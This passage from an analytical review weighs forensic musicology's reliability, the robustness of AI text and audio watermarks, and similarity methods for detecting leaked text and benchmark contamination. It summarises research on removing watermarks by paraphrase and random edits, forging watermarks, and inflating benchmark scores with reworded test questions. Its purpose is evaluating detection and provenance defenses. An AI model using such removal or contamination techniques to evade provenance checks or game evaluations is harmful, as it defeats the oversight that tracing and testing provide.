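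In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) recruited 83 people, nearly two thirds of them experienced or professional musicians. For each set of excerpts, participants heard a reference and two others, then chose which of the two, if either, better matched the reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. The 300 sets included alleged plagiarism, cover versions and AI-generated music, and at least three people judged each set.

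Average agreement was 77.3%, ranging from 75.0% for harmony to 81.6% for melody. If these figures are the share of people who chose the most popular answer, they are less impressive than they seem, because three people choosing at random among three answers would average about 71% in the cases where at least two of them agreed.

A statistic called kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For melody, kappa was about 0.6 in the cover versions, the alleged plagiarism cases and the AI examples that had been in the news, so musicians clearly heard some of the same things in these sets. Kappa never exceeded 0.19 in a set of AI-generated excerpts that the researchers had made themselves. They attribute the low agreement to audible faults in those excerpts.

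Earlier studies that measured only overall similarity often found low agreement, so Batlle-Roca and colleagues recommend asking about one feature at a time. This supports musicologists' practice of comparing works feature by feature. But the researchers chose most of the excerpts because they were known to be similar, and they warn that agreement might be lower for random pairs. The participants also never had to say whether anyone had copied, and experts who agree that two melodies match could still be wrong about why.

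### Describing similarities and concluding that someone copied

In *The Evidentiary Use and Misuse of Forensic Musicology in Copyright Litigation* (2024), the law professor Alfred Yen accepts that musicologists can help a jury find similarities between songs and understand whether those similarities suggest copying. But in a longer summary of the article, he argues that courts should no longer let experts testify that the defendant did or didn't copy, because those conclusions aren't reliable enough to be admissible under the Federal Rules of Evidence.

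A witness could testify that 11 notes match and that she found the matching phrase in only 3 of 10,000 earlier songs, a search the other side can repeat. She could not testify, as Arrand Parsons did in *Selle v. Gibb*, that two people couldn't have written the songs independently.

Practitioners accept part of this, and Musicologize also leaves the question of infringement to the court. Yen's limit is stricter, because he would also exclude the expert's answer on whether someone copied, which is a question of fact. The musicologist George Saadi has more confidence in the profession's methods. In *More Than Meets the Ear* (2021), he writes that only rigorous methods can turn a musician's instinct into an expert opinion fit for court.

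Rigor makes an analysis easier to repeat, but a repeatable method can still be wrong every time. Yen's position seems right, at least until somebody measures how often musicologists' conclusions about copying are correct. The restriction should also apply to defense experts who testify that a songwriter worked independently, since nobody has measured their accuracy either.

### Experts whom the parties hire

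A court also doesn't see a random sample of expert opinion. Suppose one musicologist in five would find a certain pair of songs suspiciously alike. A lawyer who consults five of them independently has a 67% chance of finding at least one who thinks so, because 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The jury hears only from that one, so the testimony is misleading even though every expert is honest.

The selection can also work in the other direction. Musicologize says that a leading expert tells clients plainly when they have no case, and some of those clients presumably give up. McBrearty also finishes his own comparison before he reads what the client believes, which helps protect him from being influenced by that belief, but the jury can't tell from this how many other experts the lawyer asked.

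*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes a remedy called blind expertise. An intermediary chooses and pays a qualified expert, who doesn't know which side asked for the opinion. RAND, an American research organization, has studied a similar arrangement for forensic evidence in criminal trials, and has also studied giving experts feedback from a panel of their peers. Blinding should be easy to arrange in music cases, since an expert can compare two scores without knowing who is suing. A lawyer could still ask several blinded experts and use only the most helpful report, so the court would need to see every report.

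Expert testimony may not affect the verdict much. *Do Experts Matter?* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2022) simulated a music copyright lawsuit and found that opposing musicologists had little or no effect on jurors, but a single court-appointed expert had a significant effect on people without musical training.

One likely reason is that jurors can't tell which expert to believe, so their testimony cancels out. McBrearty writes that the experts in the "Blurred Lines" trial contradicted each other and that the jury had little time to absorb what they said. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports a similar result from experiments outside music, in which competing testimony alone didn't help unsophisticated people decide the way sophisticated people did.

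Lee and Moshirnia consider several reforms, including more court-appointed experts and no expert testimony at all. They also worry that little-known musicians may be unable to afford a musicologist. Court-appointed experts would help with cost and with how experts are selected. But Lee and Moshirnia's result is about experts' influence on jurors, not their accuracy. If jurors follow a neutral expert, they will follow that expert's mistakes too, so the lack of a known error rate matters more.

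Pointing out similarities might change what people hear. In a later project, *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, Lee and Moshirnia set out to test their hypothesis that people find two works substantially similar more often when someone tells them what to listen for. If they are right, an expert who only describes similarities, as Yen recommends, could still push a jury toward finding infringement.

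### What a court decision can prove

Most of these studies treat the court's decision as the correct answer. McBrearty questions this. He considers the "Blurred Lines" verdict wrong and would give a point to any listener or program that disagreed with it. *Von der „armseligen Allerweltsfloskel“ zur „schöpferischen Eigenart“*, a study of German rulings on musical plagiarism from 1966 to 2020, reports that courts have no objective standards for such cases and calls their decisions relatively arbitrary.

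Even if courts were perfectly consistent, they would hear an unusual selection of disputes. Defendants usually settle when a song is an obvious copy, and plaintiffs usually drop hopeless claims. The 40 cases that Yuan and colleagues studied include one example of the obvious copying that is usually missing from court rulings. In *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, from Japan, the two melodies are 100% identical. No court ruled on the case, but it is in the archive because the publisher publicly admitted the infringement and fired the songwriter.

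In an earlier experiment with 17 cases, the same team mixed disputed pairs of songs with random, undisputed pairs. Participants were right about nearly all the random pairs but agreed with the courts on only 50% to 60% of the disputed ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a score of nearly 80%, so listeners' measured accuracy depends on the mixture the researcher chooses. Jurors face mostly hard pairs, unlike people who screen new songs before release, who face mostly easy ones.

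McBrearty doubts that trials are such close contests. A judge lets a case go to a jury if the claim isn't weak enough to dismiss, even if the sides aren't evenly matched. McBrearty thinks a sample in which 45% of defendants lost has an unusually high share of infringement, and he suspects that the participants said "infringement" too often. His objection is fair for trials, but the selection problem remains because the obvious copies still settle before anyone rules on them.

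Court decisions can also depend on something that listeners never heard. Yuan and colleagues cite the lack of access to the plaintiff's song in *Selle v. Gibb* and *Repp v. Webber*. A participant who noticed the strong resemblance in those cases and called it infringement was marked wrong. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, a drum pattern in a commercial was nearly identical to the plaintiff's and used similar sounds, but it was too ordinary to show copying.

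A verdict of "no infringement" may mean that the defendant never heard the song, that the shared part is free for anyone to use, or that the defendant copied too little to infringe. The tattoo in *Sedlik* was a copy of the photograph, and the jury still found no infringement. Agreement with courts therefore measures how well someone predicts verdicts, and is only weak evidence of how well they detect whether one work derives from another.

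### Tests in which the answer is known

A better test uses works whose origin the researcher controls. In *SSIMuse*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) took excerpts of one to eight bars from piano arrangements and planted them in unrelated pieces, sometimes at a different speed. At every speed they compared, their new detector was better than three others at ranking pieces with planted copies above those without.

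The detectors did less well on real disputes. Ji and colleagues gave them 29 songs that had allegedly plagiarized others, along with the 29 originals. The best detector picked the right original for 24. On 18 songs that courts had found to infringe, with 39 possible originals, the best detectors picked the right one for only nine. That is still far better than guessing, which would usually find one or none. But people who borrow a tune usually change more than its speed, so a detector that finds planted copies can still miss the kind that end up in court.

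Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, used several detectors to search a music generator's complete training data for close matches to its output, then had listeners judge the matches. CLAP, a general-purpose audio model, flagged 56 outputs, but listeners judged 55 of the matches unrelated. The team's own detector, which looks for different versions of the same work, flagged 59, of which listeners judged 29 unrelated. Even with the complete training data, the team still relied on listeners to decide whether an output came from a particular track.

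*Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024; reposted January 2026) proposes a study of how much alteration people overlook, but reports no results. The researchers would write five short piano tracks and change the melody, rhythm and chords of each by about 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. Those levels give 64 combinations, or 62 without the unchanged version and the one with everything changed. People would then say which pairs sounded plagiarized, showing what changes hide a copy best. To measure false alarms, the study would also need pairs in which neither track was derived from the other.

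A test of musicologists could combine these ideas:

1. The organizers give 60 songwriters an unfamiliar tune and pay them to reuse it in disguise. Another 60 get the same instructions about genre, tempo, chords and subject but never hear the tune.
2. Musicologists, ordinary listeners and programs compare each new song with the tune. Nobody tells them how many are copies, and the programmers fix their cutoffs beforehand on other songs.
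3. The organizers tell half of the musicologists, chosen at random, that the owner of the tune is paying them, and tell the rest that the new songwriter is.
4. Everyone's answers go on record before the organizers reveal which songs are copies.

The shared instructions matter because they make the innocent songs resemble the tune in style, as innocent songs often do in real disputes. The third step would show how much an expert's opinion depends on who pays. With 60 innocent songs, the test could give only a rough error rate. A musicologist who raised no false alarms might have an actual false alarm rate of up to about 5%.

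Subconscious copying, which the court suspected in "My Sweet Lord", needs a different experimental design because songwriters can't do it on request. The organizers could play the tune in the background to a randomly chosen half of a group of songwriters, then ask everyone for a new song a month later. If musicologists found the tune in 12% of the exposed group's songs and 4% of the others, about 8% of the exposed group's songs would contain it because of the exposure. The musicologists couldn't tell which songs those were, and a third of the resemblances they found in that group would be coincidences.

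## Do watermarks and provenance records survive rewriting and re-recording?

If a work carries a planted signal such as a watermark, a copy can be identified without judging whether the two works are alike, but only while the signal survives. Supporters of marking expect a good watermark to survive most changes that leave a copy worth having. Critics expect it to disappear as soon as someone paraphrases the text or re-records the song, so that it would mostly detect copying by people who didn't try to disguise it.

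### A random walk that forgets the mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, give the most general argument against watermarks. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly making the output worse. They prove that no strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

1. The person removing the mark can judge whether a candidate output answers the prompt about as well as the original did.
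2. That person can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a reasonable number of these changes can lead from one good output to almost any other.

Someone can remove a watermark by making many small random changes to the marked text, keeping each version a good answer to the original prompt. After enough changes, the final text is almost independent of the text they started with. The secret key influenced only that starting text, so the final text is almost independent of the key too. A detector that flags 1% of texts written without the key will then flag this one about 1% of the time. The person doesn't need to know the key or which watermark the developer used.

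The publisher who marked advance copies by choosing between two words at 20 places in a story gives a simple example. Suppose each step picks one of the 20 places at random and flips a new coin for the word there. After t steps, the expected number of places that still match the marked copy is:

> 10 + 10 × 0.95ᵗ

The average number of matching places falls from 20 at the start to 13.6 after 20 steps and 10.5 after 60. An unrelated copy would match at 10 places on average, so the watermark is almost gone, and the story still reads as well as before.

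The second assumption doesn't hold for every kind of mark. In the ferryman letter, changing the third plank to the fourth would ruin the text for a reader who wants the key. The good outputs therefore fall into separate regions, one for each hiding place, and the walk never leaves the region where it began. A mark carried by a fact, such as the invented entry in an address file, can survive as long as the copier doesn't know the fact is false. But developers want marked text to be as good as unmarked text, so they put output watermarks into choices that don't affect quality. The walk randomizes those choices, which removes the watermark.

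Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to detectors in general. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, between machine text and human text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since a detector also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags, it follows that:

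> true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Averaging this limit over all possible thresholds gives the bound in the paper:

> AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is 0.1, AUROC can't exceed 0.595, and if TV is 0.5, it can't exceed 0.875. As models learn to write more like people, TV shrinks and even the best possible detector gets closer to guessing.

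A watermark keeps the total variation distance (TV) between marked and human text large for anyone who holds the key. The watermark favors certain "green" tokens, and marked text has far more of them than human text, so the bound on detector performance allows nearly perfect detection until someone rewrites the text. Rewriting reduces TV, and the bound then starts to limit detection.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between batches of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. Suppose 55% of machine texts have some feature and 45% of human texts do. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% could catch only 1.2% of machine texts from one text each. Given 500 texts by the same writer, it could identify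 a machine about 98% of the time. A longer text can also help, because it contains more evidence.

Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how many samples can be collected. A school with a year of a student's essays, or a company investigating a website with thousands of pages, can collect many, but someone whose address appears in one short message can't. More samples also don't help if rewriting removes the difference completely, and only experiments can show how much of it remains after ordinary rewriting.

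### What paraphrase leaves of a text watermark

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) tested a watermark meant for stolen models. A thief who has a model's weights can switch off a watermark that a separate program adds as the model generates text, so the researchers put theirs into the weights. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. They trained three experts to favor a secret list of tokens, called green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the marked model, finds the places where those experts were active, and counts the green tokens that follow.

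With a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector caught 95.3% of marked texts from the language model OLMoE and 91.6% from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. After a different language model paraphrased the texts, those figures fell to 34.9% and 57.0%. The paraphrases stayed close to the original meaning, scoring 0.63 on a similarity scale where two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

The detector flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts that had gone through the same paraphrasing. This control is important because an alteration can also raise the false positive rate. When models without the watermark always output the most likely next token, the detector wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of their texts. With a threshold based only on the unmarked OLMoE model's output, the detector would have flagged 4.7% of human texts, so te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using four kinds of innocent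 text.

At these rates, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 paraphrased texts came from the marked OLMoE model. The detector would flag about 35 of them and 9 of the other 900, so about 80% of its flags would be correct. It would miss about 65 texts from the model, so an unflagged text would still have a 6.8% chance of coming from it, compared with 10% before the test.

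The paraphrased texts also support Chakraborty's reply. Suppose an account posts 20 texts and an investigator acts only if the detector flags at least three. If the results were independent, the investigator would catch about 99% of accounts that posted paraphrased text from the marked model and wrongly accuse about one innocent account in a thousand. The true rate of wrong accusations could be higher because this watermark's green list never changes, so a person who favors many of the green words might trigger the detector repeatedly.

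### Marks in words and marks in meaning

Sentence-level watermarks should cope better with paraphrase, because they attach the signal to meaning. Li and colleagues compared AliMark with eight other schemes, including Kirchenbauer's green list, Google's SynthID-Text, and two earlier sentence-level watermarks, SemStamp and PMark. The following detection rates are for continuations of book passages by a small open model, with a false positive rate of 1%:

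| Watermark | No change | Each sentence paraphrased separately | Whole text paraphrased by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| SemStamp | 91% | 66% | 17% |
| PMark | 97% | 83% | 29% |
| AliMark | 100% | 94% | 60% |

Detection by the sentence-level schemes fell much more when the paraphraser could split and merge sentences, which GPT-3.5 did in most texts. Across two models and two text collections, AliMark detected 29% to 60% of texts after the two strongest kinds of paraphrase, while SynthID-Text detected at most 6%.

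After sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, SynthID-Text caught only about one marked text in seventeen at a false positive rate of 1%, although its AUROC, a less strict measure, was still 0.905. Anyone who uses a detector to accuse people needs to know the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

AliMark's robustness takes a lot of computation. Each sentence carries eight bits, and only about one candidate in 256 matches all of them by chance, so the model writes 64 candidates for every sentence to find a close match. When Li and colleagues cut the number of candidates to eight and allowed 5% false positives, detection after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase fell from 67% to 30%. The models they watermarked were small by current standards, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. A current model could probably rephrase more freely without losing the meaning, so detection might now be lower.

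Another option is to improve the detector, which also works on text that is already watermarked. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, observe that paraphrasing damages a green-list watermark unevenly. The standard test counts green tokens over the whole text, so heavily edited parts dilute the evidence from lightly edited ones. Their detector instead scores overlapping windows of about 50 tokens. It then paraphrases the text further and checks how much each window's score changes, because the scores of watermarked text tend to be more stable. A trained classifier combines these measurements.

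At a false positive rate of 1%, the new detector identified 84% of marked texts after one paraphrase, compared with 42% for the standard test. After eight paraphrases, it identified 64%, compared with 24%. If eight rounds had completed the random walk in *Watermarks in the Sand*, both rates would have fallen to about 1%. Repeated paraphrasing by one model evidently leaves a text closer to its starting point than the theorem assumes. Someone determined to remove the mark could change the text more, but many people who rewrite a chatbot's answer won't try to remove it.

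A trained classifier's false positive rate might not hold for kinds of writing it wasn't trained on. When Mansouri and colleagues trained theirs on books and tested it on news, its AUROC after one paraphrase was 0.89 instead of 0.96, and they say nobody has yet established how well the thresholds transfer. They tested only English prose. Translation can weaken detection further. They cite a 2024 experiment in which translating text reduced a watermark detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.67.

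### Changing the pitch of a marked recording

Changing a recording's key has caused far more trouble for audio watermarks than for a musicologist's comparison, which it hardly affects. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rebuilt nine watermarking schemes and applied 22 types of alteration to marked speech and singing. They measured the share of the hidden message's bits that a detector read correctly; guessing would get about 50% right.

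After pitch shifting, all nine watermarking schemes recovered less than 60% of the bits, even when the altered recordings sounded good. Changing a recording's length without changing its pitch also defeated most schemes, but three that repeat their pattern throughout the recording recovered over 80%. MP3 compression and added noise harmed several schemes less, partly because developers had included such changes in training.

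Wen and colleagues also re-recorded watermarked audio played through a loudspeaker. At half a meter, seven of the nine schemes dropped to about the level of guessing. At five meters, the other two also did badly. They used only five recordings for each scheme, but a fall from nearly perfect to random is hard to explain by chance. Software that changed the speaker's voice reduced every scheme they tried it on to roughly 50%.

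An owner can't repair a watermark after releasing a recording. A company can update its software when someone discovers a weakness, but copies already in circulation keep the old mark.

A recording of a new performance won't contain the original recording's watermark or match its fingerprint. Only a mark in the notes would carry over.

### Marks inside the compressed description

Three 2026 schemes put the watermark into the compressed description that a decoder uses to rebuild the sound. They are mainly a response to neural codecs, trained compression programs that can remove the faint patterns older watermarks add to finished audio.

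MusicMark (Yun and colleagues) marks songs during generation. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) and DeltaMark, the method in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026), instead mark existing speech by passing it through a codec and changing the compressed form.

| Scheme | Tested on | A strong result | A weak result | False positives |
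|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicMark | Songs | 99.4% average accuracy at detecting the mark, over 20 alterations | Full message read in 26% of songs after one codec | No fixed rate |
| NeuMark | Speech | Average detection score of 0.95, over 18 conditions | 0.50, or guessing, after one codec | No fixed rate |
| DeltaMark | Speech | 89% detected after four passes through a codec | 7% detected after a different codec | Target of 1%, but 15% with added white noise |

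MusicMark's result is the most relevant to disguised songs. Yun and colleagues retrained an older watermark, AudioSeal, on the same music and alterations as MusicMark. AudioSeal's detector then read the full 16-bit message in 40% of altered songs, compared with 87% for MusicMark. This suggests MusicMark's advantage comes from where it puts the mark and not only from better training.

MusicMark is better at detecting a watermark in a song than at identifying whose it is. After songs passed through one codec, it detected the watermark every time and read 93.3% of the bits correctly, but it recovered the full 16-bit message in only 34% of songs. That is close to the 33% (0.933¹⁶) expected if bit errors were independent. A message that identifies the service or the user is useful only if nearly every bit is right, or if the message includes spare bits for correcting errors.

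Yun and colleagues also tested a "cover-song attack", which changed the singer's voice but kept the melody, lyrics and instrumental backing. The detector read the full message in 94% of songs. A real cover version usually replaces the backing too, so this test is much easier than its name suggests. When they changed the speed, which also changes the pitch, they recovered 69% of the messages. They didn't test a change of pitch alone, the alteration that defeated all nine older schemes.

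NeuMark also had some trouble with speed changes of up to 20%. Its two versions scored 0.88 and 0.90 for detection, higher than the five older schemes in the comparison but lower than NeuMark scored after most other alterations. Wu and colleagues calculated these scores by averaging the detector's confidence on marked and unmarked speech, so they don't show how many unmarked recordings a detector in actual use would wrongly flag.

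DeltaMark's results show why the false positive rate has to be measured separately for each alteration. Brulec and colleagues chose one detection threshold, aiming for an average false positive rate of 1%, and used it for every alteration. When they added white noise, the detector caught 99.7% of marked recordings but also flagged 15.1% of unmarked ones. Their method also lowers sound quality, mostly because of the codec. They didn't test changes of pitch or speed.

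Both speech schemes handled DAC, a codec they hadn't been trained on, but failed with another. So a developer can't assume that a mark will survive the next codec to become popular.

In *MARC*, Xu, Liu and Yin (2026) designed a watermark for generators that produce audio one token at a time. They group tokens that codecs tend to confuse and encode the signal in the choice of group, so swapping two tokens in the same group doesn't change the signal. On unaltered audio, the detector read 97.3% of the bits correctly. They report that it could also extract the watermark after the audio had passed through various codecs and after a second watermark was added. But the detector starts from a claimed message and checks whether the audio fits it. The evaluation can also supply the type of alteration and its settings, which an investigator would normally have to guess.

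### Missing records and forged marks

Provenance records are much easier to lose than watermarks. Wen and colleagues note that ordinary processing can strip an audio file's metadata. A re-recording or screenshot is a new file that doesn't carry the original's record. Even a record that stays attached no longer matches the file after an edit unless the editing software signs a new one. The C2PA standard also lets a watermark or fingerprint point to a stored copy of the record, but this link fails if the watermark can't be read or the fingerprint no longer matches.

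Outsiders can also forge text watermarks without the key, as Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Their attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the same knowledge helped them remove watermarks. A forged watermark could make a company appear responsible for a dangerous text that its model didn't generate.

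Making a watermark more robust can make it easier to forge. A pattern that stays the same in every output is easier to detect after heavy editing, but it is also easier for outsiders to learn. Signed provenance records are much harder to forge because a forger needs the private key. A valid record is therefore stronger evidence than a watermark, but it is more easily lost.

### Searching a provider's own outputs

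*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed a detection method that doesn't need a watermark. The provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider converts it into an embedding, finds the stored output closest in meaning, and flags the text if the similarity is above a threshold. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so it should be close to its original.

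Checking texts against 15 million stored outputs detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones. No watermark in Li's comparison did as well after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase, although the two experiments used different texts and paraphrasers.

Retrieval judges similarity, so like a search for similar songs, it produces more false matches as the collection grows. Suppose an innocent text has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching any particular stored output. With 15 million outputs, about 1.5% of innocent texts would match something. With 10 billion, nearly all of them would. The provider therefore has to raise the similarity threshold as the store grows, which makes it miss more paraphrases. Short or conventional answers are the hardest cases, because many people write nearly the same thing.

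A stored output has a date and an account attached, which is the kind of evidence Ronald Selle lacked in his copyright suit against the Bee Gees. This record can show that the model produced a passage before the suspicious text appeared. But the user may have written the passage first and asked the chatbot to polish it, so the provider would also need to check the user's side of the conversation.

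Logging outputs creates a high privacy risk for the material that most needs protection. If the ferryman's sister asks a chatbot to help her write a letter about the key, the provider's log will contain the secret, and anyone who breaks into the log can read it. Even a search tool that answers only yes or no could let someone who suspects what the letter said check a guess. Deleting logs after a few weeks would reduce the risk, but the provider could then no longer recognize older outputs.

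Retrieval also works only when a company keeps logs, so it can't cover someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Neither a retrieval match nor an output watermark identifies the training document behind the text. To find that document, the developer would have to search the training data by meaning and again decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

### Tests with secret alterations

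Most of these figures come from the people who designed the watermark or detector, and they chose the alterations as well. Developers often train on the same types of change that they later test, and several audio studies don't fix a false positive rate. A public test could settle much of the disagreement if the organizers kept the alterations secret:

1. Developers submit their marking tools and detectors, with thresholds already fixed.
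2. The organizers mark some items and leave others unmarked, then apply the same alterations to both. They announce only the general types, such as paraphrase, translation, pitch change and re-recording.
3. Readers or listeners who don't know which items carry a mark judge whether each altered version is still worth having. Detectors lose nothing for missing a mark in a ruined copy.
4. The organizers publish detection and false positive rates separately for each type of alteration and for short and long items.

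The test would need about 3,000 unmarked items for each type of alteration, with no false alarms among them, to show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%. Yun and colleagues had only about 111 marked examples for most alterations. The test would also need new alterations every year, since developers would train on the old ones.

The EU's code of practice calls for robustness only as far as it is technically feasible, and a test like this would give regulators a way to decide what is feasible. Outsiders could run part of it without the companies' help, using the free detectors that the code requires. A detector that returns only yes or no would be enough, because testers could calculate error rates by counting the results.

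## Do song-comparison methods work on private and hazardous text?

If an output has no watermark, or rewriting has removed it, someone has to compare the output with a source. Forensic musicologists have long made such comparisons, and AI developers might reasonably borrow their methods. These may not all work on private or hazardous text, because a song is valuable for how it sounds, whereas a text like the ferryman's letter is sensitive because of what it says. No published study appears to have tried a musicologist's full procedure on leaked text, but researchers have tested similar ideas on novels, exam questions and private records. Their results help show which parts of the procedure would carry over.

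### Counting shared events and characters

In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured exact and non-literal copying separately. For exact copying, they gave a model 200 words from one of 16 popular books, asked it to continue, and compared the result with the book's next 50 words. Their measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. They counted any score above 0.8 as copying. The ferryman sentence with four changed words would score 0.89 and count as a copy, but the boatman paraphrase would not.

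To test for non-literal copying, they used study guides to 118 novels. GPT-4 listed about twenty important events from each guide's plot summary. The model under test then received the opening of a story based on one of those events and had to write an original story from it. Another language model checked the story for each listed event, and a program searched it for the characters' names, ignoring any that the prompt had supplied. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of the events or more than three of the characters.

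| Model | Exact copying | Shared events | Shared characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with an exact-match filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The filter designed by Ippolito and colleagues removed most of the exact copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. Further training to follow instructions reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3, but it raised the rate of shared events in Mixtral from 1.3% to 2.0%. GPT-4 Turbo copied less exact text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so a developer who measured only exact copying would have seen an improvement.

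The exact and non-literal rates come from different books and tasks, so they can't show which kind of copying is more common. Some of the shared events may also be coincidence, because the opening already points the story toward the novel's plot and the score gives a stock event as much weight as an unusual one. Stories by a model that had never encountered the novel would show how many matches to expect by chance.

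### Paraphrase and style

In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tried to predict copying before a model writes anything. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the model's continuation would closely match a book, using the lists of numbers the model computes to represent the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier was right 92% of the time, or 94% when it also received the passage that came next in the book.

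These figures leave out the hardest cases, because the test used only the 30% of outputs closest to the source and the 30% furthest from it. When Zhang and colleagues tested non-literal copying of characters and events, accuracy fell to 47–63%, where guessing would get about 50%. The dataset was also smaller, so the classifier might improve with more examples. Zhang and colleagues say that detecting paraphrase will need clearer standards for what counts as a leak.

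Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, propose such standards for EU copyright law. Their framework, PSALM, has ten evaluators. Six compare writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and world-building. The other four consider parody, pastiche, quotation and *scènes à faire*, the stock elements of a genre. Each evaluator gives a language model several narrow tasks. One task is to compare vocabulary, word length and formality while ignoring meaning, and rate their similarity on a five-level scale. The program then combines the answers.

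Scharrenberg and Sun applied the framework to small Llama models before and after training on translations of historical Dutch literature. The models' writing had some similarity to the books even before this training, which gives a useful baseline, much as a search of prior art does for a musicologist. The training raised similarity in every category that bears on infringement. An unlearning method reduced it again but left detectable traces. Scharrenberg and Sun caution that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Until then, a high score is a reason to compare two texts closely, but it doesn't establish that one infringes the other.

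### Exam questions in other words

Exam questions resemble private records more than novels do, because their value lies in their content. If a language model trains on the questions in a test, its score no longer shows how well it handles new questions. Developers call this contamination, and they usually look for it by searching the training data for runs of words from the test.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily rewording defeats this search. A language model reworded test questions, changing "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". After training on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama 2 13B improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original exam. On a school mathematics test, the same method raised its score from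 28.7% to 95.3%. The rewording removed the matching text but kept most of what helped the model answer.

They then compared detectors on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects. Half of the pairs were a question and its reworded version, and the rest were random. The table gives each detector's range of F1 scores, which combine the share of copies it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 ranges from 0 for a detector that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect detector.

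| Detector | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search, English model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embedding search, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search, then a language-model judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Embedding search alone was unreliable because no single similarity cutoff suited every subject. A cutoff of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. The best method used embeddings only to make a shortlist, then used a language model to determine whether each pair matched.

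The random pairs made this test fairly easy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-step search on real training data for Olmo 3, an open model. They looked for training items whose solution would also solve a test problem, and found at least one for every problem in one programming benchmark and for 76% of the problems in another. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs, and all the filters together removed at most 11%.

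In a manual check, the judge caught at least 96% of fully equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of pairs that didn't match. But it missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one task formed part of the other. Missing partial matches is a serious problem for private text, because a letter's only secret may be in a single sentence.

Some developers still rely on word matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens from 208 benchmarks and acknowledges that the search won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

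Loosening the cutoff creates the opposite problem. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) found that most of the items a permissive similarity threshold removed from its data weren't contamination. Many problems shared a template but had different numbers or names, much as many songs share a stock figure. Having a language model judge the unclear cases one by one fixed most of these errors. Whether such a variant counts as a copy depends on what needs protecting. For example, a mathematics problem with new numbers may still teach the same method, but an address with a different house number belongs to someone else.

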